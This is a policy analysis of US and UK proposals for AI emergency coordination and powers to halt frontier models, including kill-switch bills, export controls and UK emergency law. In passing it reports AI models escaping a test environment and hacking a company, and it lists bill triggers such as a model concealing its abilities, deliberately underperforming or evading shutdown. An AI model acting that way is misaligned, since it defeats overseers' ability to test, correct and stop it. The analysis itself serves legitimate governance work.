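New bodies can also make coordination worse. Between October 2024 and October 2026, American presidents and departments gave parts of this work to Commerce, Homeland Security, the Treasury, the NSA and the director of national intelligence. An engineer with an urgent worry about a model would now have several places to call, and none of the published documents explains which of them would alert the others. Some overlap is still useful, because one office may catch what another misses.

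Governments could make the work easier to check without revealing much. Egan and colleagues recommended that their proposed interagency group report regularly to Congress and that the government review each incident afterwards. Officials could also publish each exercise's date, the organisations that took part and the share of recommendations carried out. In 2024, CISA released some of this information about its exercises, apparently without harm.

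### Scores

Most proposals in this section asked agencies to act, so an order that binds only agencies counts as binding here. The TRAINS Taskforce counts as voluntary because the Commerce Department could not order other departments to join. The date given for each score is the date of the latest evidence for it.

| Country | Measure | Score | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | Agreed threshold for an emergency response | No action | The NSA's threshold only identifies models of interest |
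| US | Government coordinator for reports of dangerous capabilities | No action | Companies disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses by choice |
| US | National Security Memorandum of 2024 | Revoked (June 2026) | The replacement mainly concerns the government's own use of AI |
| US | TRAINS Taskforce | Voluntary (November 2024) | No joint assessment publicly known |
| US | AI information-sharing centre | Pending (July 2025) | No clear sign that it has opened |
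| US | AI in CISA's response playbooks | Pending (July 2025) | No revised version publicly known |
| US | Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Binding by executive action (August 2026) | Has a working tool; covers software flaws only; companies may decline |
| US | Exercises with AI companies | Voluntary (September 2024) | Did not rehearse loss of control |
| US | Pentagon steering committee | Binding in statute (December 2025) | Plans for one department; report due January 31, 2027 |
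| US | Interagency group on AI and national security | Binding by executive action (December 2026) | The task force has 120 days; CISA has no visible role |
| US and China | Channel for AI incidents | Pending (September 2026) | No public evidence of use or testing |
| UK | Loss-of-control scenario in the National Risk Register | No action (January 2025) | The classified assessment may contain one |
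| UK | Exercises with AI companies | No action | None publicly known |

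## Power to halt a model in the United States

The reporting laws, the clearinghouse and the AI task force might all alert officials to a dangerous model, but none of them gives anyone the power to stop it. By December 2026, neither Congress nor any state was known to have enacted a law specifically to grant that power, though legislators had a growing number of proposals for such a law. The federal government used export controls to take two models off the market in June 2026.

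### Four measures that share a name

People use "kill switch" for at least four different measures. A shutdown duty requires a company to be able to stop its own model, for example by cutting off users and ending every running copy, but lets the company decide when to do so. A release ban forbids a company from releasing a model that is too dangerous. The company usually judges the danger itself and can be held accountable for that judgement later, unless the law also requires approval in advance. An official stop order lets a minister or agency head order the company to stop the model, and the company can challenge the order in court afterwards. Under the fourth measure, only a court can order the stop, so officials have to convince a judge first.

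The measures depend on each other. A stop order achieves little if the company has never worked out how to shut the model down. Nor does a shutdown duty achieve much if the company would rather keep the model running. A release ban doesn't cover a model the company keeps for its own use unless it also covers internal use.

New York's RAISE Act included a release ban until the March 2026 amendments removed it, and campaigners still want one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal by Hamza Chaudhry published on December 4, 2026, would require independent testing before a system is used or deployed and would ban the most dangerous systems outright.

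### What general laws already allow

Export controls are the only general power the government is known to have used to halt a frontier model. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that access stopped on June 12 and resumed on July 1, the day after the department lifted the controls.

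The halt was complete partly because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. A company able to do so might have kept its American customers. Export rules also generally exclude software that anyone can already download, and they do not obviously cover a model that only Americans use inside an American company. Within those limits the power is strong, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

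The other candidates fit less well:

- The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders first and control how materials, services and facilities are allocated. An aggressive lawyer might argue that this includes moving computing power away from a dangerous training run, but Congress wrote the law to get things made.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A model that an American company built and runs at home is a poor match.
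- The Federal Trade Commission can ask a federal court to stop a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury. In 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete models built from users' pictures. This suits a product on sale better than a model in a laboratory.
- State attorneys general and injured parties can ask a court for an injunction under general law, such as the law of public nuisance.

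A president who acted without any of these would have a weak legal case. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Lawyers have had little guidance, because the June controls ended before any known court ruling on them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that a later draft bill would make it harder to get court orders restricting the development of a frontier model, so he evidently thinks courts can already issue them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can actually shut a system down. Both can be right, because a court may have the power to issue an order that a company can't carry out.

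Officials may also have influence that no statute gives them. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions White House clampdowns on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies were already seeking something like permission by late 2026, although the June order on frontier models states that it creates no licensing requirement.

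### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, combined a shutdown duty, a release ban and a role for the courts. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut off the resources a customer was using.

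The release ban applied if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered a developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or complying with the law, so it could restrict a model kept inside the company.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction to halt a model, because no official could have ordered it directly. The attorney general would have had to show that the claim was more likely true than not, the ordinary civil standard. Earlier versions of the bill also let the attorney general seek penalties for careless safety practices before anything had gone wrong. The legislature narrowed that power in August, partly on Anthropic's advice, but kept the power to seek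 injunctions.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting, among other things, that it covered models based on their size and cost. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no shutdown duty, release ban or stop order.

### Two House bills on one day

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Two days later, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary stop a model.

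Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It would generally cover models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut down the whole system, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). They would also have to keep forensic records, including the model's weights, so investigators could work out what had happened.

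The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The orders would range from throttling a model's abilities, to limiting access to it, to shutting it down completely. According to Politico, the possible triggers are a model hiding its abilities or evading shutdown, loss of control, and conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, and one that had not built the switch could pay up to $2 million a day.

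CISA has yet to write the rules that would determine which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The sponsors' public descriptions don't set out a standard of proof or a special route of appeal. A company could presumably challenge an order in federal court under the general law on agency decisions.

Mark Beall, who co-wrote Gladstone's 2024 plan, which included emergency powers, backed the bill as president of the AI Policy Network. The campaign group ControlAI also backed it. Their support links the bill to people who had been asking for such a power, but does not show that they shaped its text.

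The House text of the FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce instead, and it sets out the procedure in much more detail. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending one. The bill defines "catastrophic" nearly as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of harm. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time.

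A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the department would have to show adequate evidence for its order. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days with a written finding, and could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the risk had passed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to 10 years in prison.

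Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one was issued, so a model could be off for a month and a half before a judge looked at the evidence. The department that gave the order would run the hearing before then. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a test that is fairly easy for the government to meet.

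The July text would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the kind of improvised halting power that the administration used in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, guesses that Congress was trying to take back some control from the executive.

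Neither bill is known to have advanced. Rep. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim and colleagues reported that Rep. Obernolte, who co-led the original, had not formally joined the new version by December 4.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the terms reported by Reuters, whose sources were aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

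Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would put some of the burden on the company, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts it on the government. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they published no text. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

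Anthropic then offered Congress a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

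Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself but would have to petition the federal district court in Washington. No other agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. A sensible judge would probably do so anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that the text does not require it.

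In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" and said it had been advocating them since June. After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim reports that Cimino also suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints. No revised halting clause is publicly known.

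### California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that would take the state well beyond SB 53, and in some ways beyond SB 1047. According to Bureau of AI's summary, the state would set safety standards, have outsiders test models at each stage from training to deployment, and verify how developers contain them. It could also make a company shut a model down at once in an emergency, and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The summary doesn't define an emergency or name the official who would declare one.

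In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill under which only a judge could have ordered a stop. Two years later, his administration announced recommendations for immediate shutdown orders. He recently signed bills on independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, which establish part of the system needed. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

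A day later, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the outline, states could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors published a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

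Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release, much as Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

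The bill would let the Secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. During that time, the government could stop a model but would lack the embedded evaluators who might help it identify which model to stop.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced the same week, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing law, the government doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, because the model stays off the market until the company gets approval.

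### The designs side by side

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Proof | Review | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024) | A state court, at the attorney general's request | Breach of the law, including unreasonable risk of critical harm | More likely than not | Ordinary appeal | Vetoed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Concealment, evading shutdown, loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million | Not in sponsors' summaries | Probably the general law on agencies | Before the House |
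| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Preliminary determination, then adequate evidence and a written finding | Department hearing, then a court | Revised; before the House |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | The government; details unsettled | Model judged unsafe | Unsettled | Federal court | Talks stalled; no text |
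| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Same amounts of harm, imminent and from three listed causes | Commerce must persuade the judge, without deference | The judge decides before any halt | Company promised revisions |
| California's recommendations (November 2026) | A state authority | An "emergency" | Undefined | Undefined | Legislature may act from January |
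| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger; separately, unacceptable danger before release | Not in sponsors' summary | "Due process" promised | Discussion draft |

The figure of 50 in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft measures the harm a model threatens to cause, so the government can act before anyone has died. The Kill Switch Act's lower figure of 10 counts actual deaths, so its other triggers matter more for prevention.

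The figures also don't specify how likely the harm has to be. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, which could include a 5% chance of a disaster. A judge hearing a case under Anthropic's version might well require a higher probability, because the judge would weigh the risk against the certain losses from a shutdown.

Anthropic's draft is narrow when judged by the four questions used earlier to sort proposals. It can stop a product, but it covers few firms, lists the causes for doing so and leaves officials almost no discretion. The Kill Switch Act is probably narrow too, because it lists most of its triggers and orders, though CISA's rules could change that. The FRONTIER Act is sweeping on three of the four questions, since an official judges the danger and chooses the restrictions. The SAFE AI Act is also sweeping on three.

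### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer has a new model that only its own researchers use. In a routine test, the researchers find that the model can take over an electricity grid's control systems without help. The model has not attacked or hidden anything. The company does not plan to release it but wants to keep using it for research.

The reported Senate terms mention only blocking releases, which would do nothing here. Export controls might keep the company's foreign staff away from the model, but its American staff could keep working with it. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could plausibly have argued that using the model for research, and not just evaluating it, created an unreasonable risk, but would first have needed to know about the test.

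The triggers listed in the Kill Switch Act concern a model's actions, and this model has only demonstrated a capability. The Secretary of Homeland Security could step in if the model had deliberately scored badly to hide that capability. If it hadn't hidden it, the model might not qualify unless CISA wrote its rules broadly. The company would at least have a working kill switch, but it would decide for itself whether to use it.

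The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use, and Anthropic's draft appears to as well, but both require the risk to be imminent. A developer would say that a model on a closed network threatens nobody. Officials would answer that somebody could steal the weights, or that one wrong network setting could let the model out, as happened in July. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary halt the model on a preliminary view and argue about it later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the argument to come first and let the model keep running in the meantime.

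The Secretary might never learn of a model's dangerous ability, though, because such an ability is not by itself a reportable incident under the FRONTIER Act. Only the verifiers of the largest developers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at about five companies, have to refer an imminent risk, and the Secretary does not have to act on a referral. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would fill part of the reporting gap, because its seven-day reporting duty covers abilities that could seriously advance cyberattacks.

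The SAFE AI Act handles the case best after its first 18 months. An evaluator would then test the model before researchers started using it, and the government could apply a safety standard without having to show an emergency. During the first 18 months, however, the Secretary would still have to argue about what counts as immediate. California's recommendations take a similar approach, with testing during training.

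### Objections and replies

Opponents of halting powers worry most about abuse. An official who can shut down a company's main product can use the threat to punish a critic or help a rival. Chilson raised this objection to the Center for AI Policy's bill in 2024. The June controls strengthened it because the government imposed them abruptly, through a process with little court review. Hashim interprets Anthropic's draft as an attempt to gain protection after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company.

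The usual reply is that officials already have improvised powers and will use them, so a halting statute makes abuse less likely by adding procedure. The FRONTIER Act requires written findings for final orders, hearings on request, expiry dates and notice to Congress within three days. The government needed none of these in June. I find this argument only partly persuasive.

The procedure is exclusive only when officials act substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export controls by saying that it was restricting a model to keep technology from foreign adversaries, or because of some smaller danger.

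Calvin complained that Anthropic's draft, which limits the government to one route, would probably make a halt harder to get than it is under existing law. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department were slow, or unwilling to act against a favoured company, nobody else could step in.

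Officials can also be wrong. Tests of dangerous abilities are uncertain, and a false alarm could shut down a useful product for weeks. The June suspension lasted 19 days, and outsiders can't tell whether it prevented an attack or was an overreaction. Graduated orders and short time limits reduce the harm from mistakes. Requiring a judge's approval in advance should make mistakes rarer, but a dangerous model would keep running while the judge considers the case. One compromise is a stop order that lasts a few days unless a judge extends it, but none of the proposals described here is known to include one.

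Shutting down a model can hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger. A hospital that uses the model to manage appointments, or a bank that uses it to catch fraud, would lose the service without warning. SB 1047 included a requirement that developers consider disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting a model down. The Kill Switch Act's milder orders might let officials disable one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model running. Bureau of AI argues that companies should test their shutdown procedures and record what breaks, because a shutdown order is not a working control if nobody knows what it would disrupt. Customers abroad could also lose service. In July, Politico reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch".

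None of these powers can recall a model whose weights are public. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. It would not cover an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights, or a copy that had escaped to a server in another country. Supporters can argue that this is a reason to have the power before release, when one order can still reach every copy. Still, a power to halt a model is weakest in the later stages of a loss of control.

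The last objection concerns who wrote the thresholds. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that a regulated company tends to set thresholds it can meet. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had already asked senators, in a letter of September 16 (ARI, 2026), to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Neely also gives the counterargument that a court-enforceable test is far more useful than voluntary principles.

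The figures are weak evidence of industry capture, because California had put them into law a year earlier and the FRONTIER Act also uses them. However, Anthropic had endorsed the California law. Three choices in Anthropic's draft that don't involve numbers are more important: evaluators could certify themselves, the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, and the judge would not have to defer to the department.

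### Scores

A bill counts as pending only after a member has introduced it, so even detailed discussion drafts are rated "no action." California's recommendations get the same rating because the governor-elect has promised to work on them but is not yet in office. The federal bills lapse on January 3, 2027.

| Country | Measure | Score | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US (federal) | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Revoked (June 30, 2026) | Binding by executive action until then; the general power remains |
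| US (federal) | Center for AI Policy's emergency powers | No action | No known sponsor in Congress |
| US (federal) | AI Kill Switch Act | Pending (July 2026) | Triggers depend partly on rules CISA would write |
| US (federal) | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Pending (December 2026) | Requires an imminent risk; weak early warning below the largest developers |
| US (federal) | MONITOR Act, licensing | Pending (December 2026) | Approval before release |
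| US (federal) | Senate negotiators' draft | No action (September 2026) | Talks stalled; no text published |
| US (federal) | Anthropic's draft bill | No action (October 2026) | Only a judge could order a halt |
| US (federal) | SAFE AI Act | No action (December 2026) | Discussion draft; most measures would take 18 months |
| US (California) | SB 1047 | Rejected (September 2024) | Vetoed; SB 53 has no halting power |
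| US (California) | Emergency shutdown authority | No action (November 2026) | Officially recommended; "emergency" undefined |

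## Emergency powers over AI companies in the United Kingdom

A decision made in Washington led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, including for British users. The British government had no law designed for halting a model, although the think tank CLTR had asked for one nine months earlier. By late November 2026, ministers had put a related but weaker power, to inspect developers and test models, into a cybersecurity bill that was still before Parliament.

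### CLTR's plan

CLTR timed its September 2025 report on AI emergencies for the Labour Party's annual conference. The report made 34 proposals that CLTR hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill, according to TIME. Tommy Shaffer Shane wrote both the report and CLTR's 2024 proposal on incident reporting.

The plan has four objectives, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary that Nathan Gevao wrote for the law firm Burges Salmon:

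- **Anticipation:** the government secures information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for scenarios.
- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the threats they already know about, in proportion to the risk.
- **Preparation:** the country regularly tests how the whole of society would respond, and leading AI companies take part.
- **Response:** the government has strong legal powers to make companies act quickly in an acute incident.

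In a crisis, ministers could compel AI companies to hand over information and follow directions, and could restrict access to their models if necessary. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, so that ministers would know when there was an emergency.

CLTR modelled the framework on Britain's approach to biological security, and wanted the government to publish a national AI Security Strategy like the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. That strategy covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together, because much of the response is the same whatever the cause. AI emergencies have a similar mix of causes. But while doctors and public laboratories can spot an outbreak by themselves, the first evidence that a model is out of control will probably be on its developer's servers. A power to obtain information therefore matters more for AI than for disease.

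Shaffer Shane told TIME that in a crisis requiring action within hours, the government might pull its levers and find them "not really attached to anything". He also presented the plan as an alternative to the European Union's AI Act, which regulates individual models and has annoyed the Trump administration. Britain would instead prepare for the consequences of AI without regulating the models themselves. He acknowledged that this meant accepting that companies would deploy more dangerous models, more widely, than he would ideally want.

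The plan would regulate companies lightly in normal times, but its emergency powers are closer to sweeping than narrow by the four questions used earlier. Officials could withdraw a product from public use and would have wide discretion. The trigger would presumably be a minister's judgement that a crisis had begun. The powers are narrow only in the number of firms they would cover.

### What ministers can do already

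Britain's general emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Under Part 2, the King in Council (or a senior minister, if there is no time for that) can make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning activities, confiscating property and creating criminal offences. The Act doesn't mention AI, but it defines an emergency by its effects, which include serious damage to human welfare through loss of life or disruption to energy, money, communications, transport or health services. If an AI system shut down the hospitals of a large city, ministers could easily show that this met the definition.

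Ministers can use the powers only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, regulations are urgently needed, and existing law is too slow or too weak. Each House of Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Anyone who disobeys the regulations faces at most three months in prison or a fine, which is a weak deterrent for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

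Ministers did not use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 even for COVID-19. They relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, arguing that Parliament had time to legislate. In an AI emergency, officials would therefore be using the Part 2 powers for the first time, on a technology that the drafters hadn't considered. Shaffer Shane's complaint about relying on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" presumably covers this Act.

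The phrase "about to happen" would cause the most trouble, because a company could deny that a dangerous ability seen only in a test met that condition. The word "imminent" would cause similar trouble in the American bills. The Act is much better suited to dealing with the consequences of an AI emergency than to preventing one.

Under the Communications Act 2003, a minister can have the regulator Ofcom suspend a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security, but this power is aimed at telecoms companies, not AI developers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give secret national security notices to telecommunications operators in the UK. Its definition of an operator is so broad that some AI services might count, though no such use is publicly known. Export controls worked for the US government in June, but they are little help to the UK because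 it imports most of its models.

### A developer in another country

Most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies, which limits any British power, existing or new. If criminals used an American model running in Virginia to disable computers in British hospitals, emergency regulations could make British internet providers block the model's website, require the developer's London office to answer questions, and forbid British firms to use the model.

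None of this would necessarily stop the attack, because the criminals might be in a third country and still have access to the model. The British hospitals might even lose a tool they were using to repair the damage. Only the developer could carry out an effective order, which would be to close the attackers' accounts or shut down the model. A developer would probably comply willingly in a case this clear. Compliance would be less certain if the developer disagreed with British officials about the danger, or if its own government told it to keep the model running.

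A new statute along the lines CLTR proposes could impose fines on a company's British business, settle in advance which official may give which order, and require the company to name a contact who can be reached at any hour. It would not extend British enforcement to the United States. It would be strongest against developers with staff and computers in the UK, especially Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would do almost nothing about a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

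### The AI bill, from 2024 to 2026

The Conservative government that founded AISI had preferred to let existing regulators apply general principles. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new Labour government's plans for the session of Parliament, was more cautious, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". None of the about 40 bills listed alongside the speech was on AI.

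That November the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence. Ministers then delayed it, and newspapers reported in February 2025 that the government wanted to align with the new Trump administration. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue on which the government had been losing votes in the House of Lords. Rules for a few frontier developers therefore had to wait until technology companies and the creative industries reached a settlement on copyright.

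When CLTR published its plan in September 2025, the government had not announced what the AI bill would contain or when it would consult on it. The parliamentary session ended in spring 2026 without a bill, and the King's Speech that spring did not produce one either. On June 4, peers were still debating whether there should be one. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, wanted a bill covering all sectors. Another speaker proposed that a committee of both Houses take evidence before any bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

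By the autumn, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attended Cabinet. But the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

### Amendments to the cyber bill

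There was no AI bill to amend, so supporters of emergency powers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have let the Technology Secretary immediately shut down advanced AI systems that threatened national security or human life. Sobel was not a minister, although *UK Government Proposes Regulatory Changes for AI Systems* (Miller, 2026) attributes his plan to the government.

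There is no sign that the Commons accepted it. In early September peers were still calling for an AI "kill switch" as a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The usual reply in Britain is that firms also need to depend less on foreign technology, a view reflected in the title of Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

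Sobel went further that month with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. UnHerd (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which is unusually direct evidence of a group outside government writing the text of a measure. The bill has little chance of passing. The government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

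The government took the narrower action on October 19, proposing its own AI amendment to the cyber bill. The amendment's stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting the industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

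The most detailed public description of the clause comes from an opponent, Smith (2026), who wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model.

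This is a large change from the November 2025 bill, which had no category for frontier developers. It would give the government some of what CLTR wanted under "anticipation". It is also the first British proposal with ministerial backing that would let officials demand access to a model rather than request it. No published account shows that ministers took the idea from CLTR.

Smith's description also suggests two gaps. The law would cover a developer because of who used its model, so it might not cover a dangerous model that the company kept for its own research. The description includes powers to inspect, test and penalise, but not to order a company to switch a model off. The original bill does let ministers direct regulated organisations when a cyber threat endangers national security. That power might stretch to a developer designated as a critical supplier, but the drafters had hacked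 networks in mind, which would give the developer an argument against its use.

Smith objected that the government had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day for serious scrutiny. Her criticism is fair, because the power reaches foreign companies and depends heavily on regulations nobody has seen. She also worried that developers would delay British releases. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The higher European figure fits her argument, but Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so something else must explain the 7%, such as data protection rules or commercial priorities.

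MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24. It was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety in October. It first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe the safety concerns that led them to leave, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published its findings in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

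The committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, concluded that Britain is a leader in AI security research but has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It praised AISI's work but said that the voluntary cooperation AISI relies on cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. A power to stop a model would matter most when there is such a disagreement.

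The report names ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. California's SB 53 offers a useful comparison, since it was already in force.

| Gap in the UK | Does SB 53 address it? |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Partly; it defines catastrophic risk |
| Statutory powers for access to models | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | No; developers only describe their use of outside assessors |
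| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly; large developers send risk summaries |
| Evidence of safety before release | Partly; developers publish reports, but need no approval |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes, mostly after someone has been hurt |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing weights | No |
| Liability and redress | No |
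| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly; only for some staff |

On this reading, one American state had at least partly addressed five of the ten, but had done nothing about access or halting, the areas where CLTR wanted Britain to act.

The committee recommended filling the gaps on access, incident reporting and the power to stop deployment, although the government's own clause had been public for three weeks when members agreed the report. The clause was not yet law, and while it might eventually provide some access, it would leave several of the other gaps unchanged.

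The committee suggested that Britain may need five approaches together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would apply at all times and let the company decide how to meet it, whereas CLTR's emergency powers would apply only once a minister invoked them.

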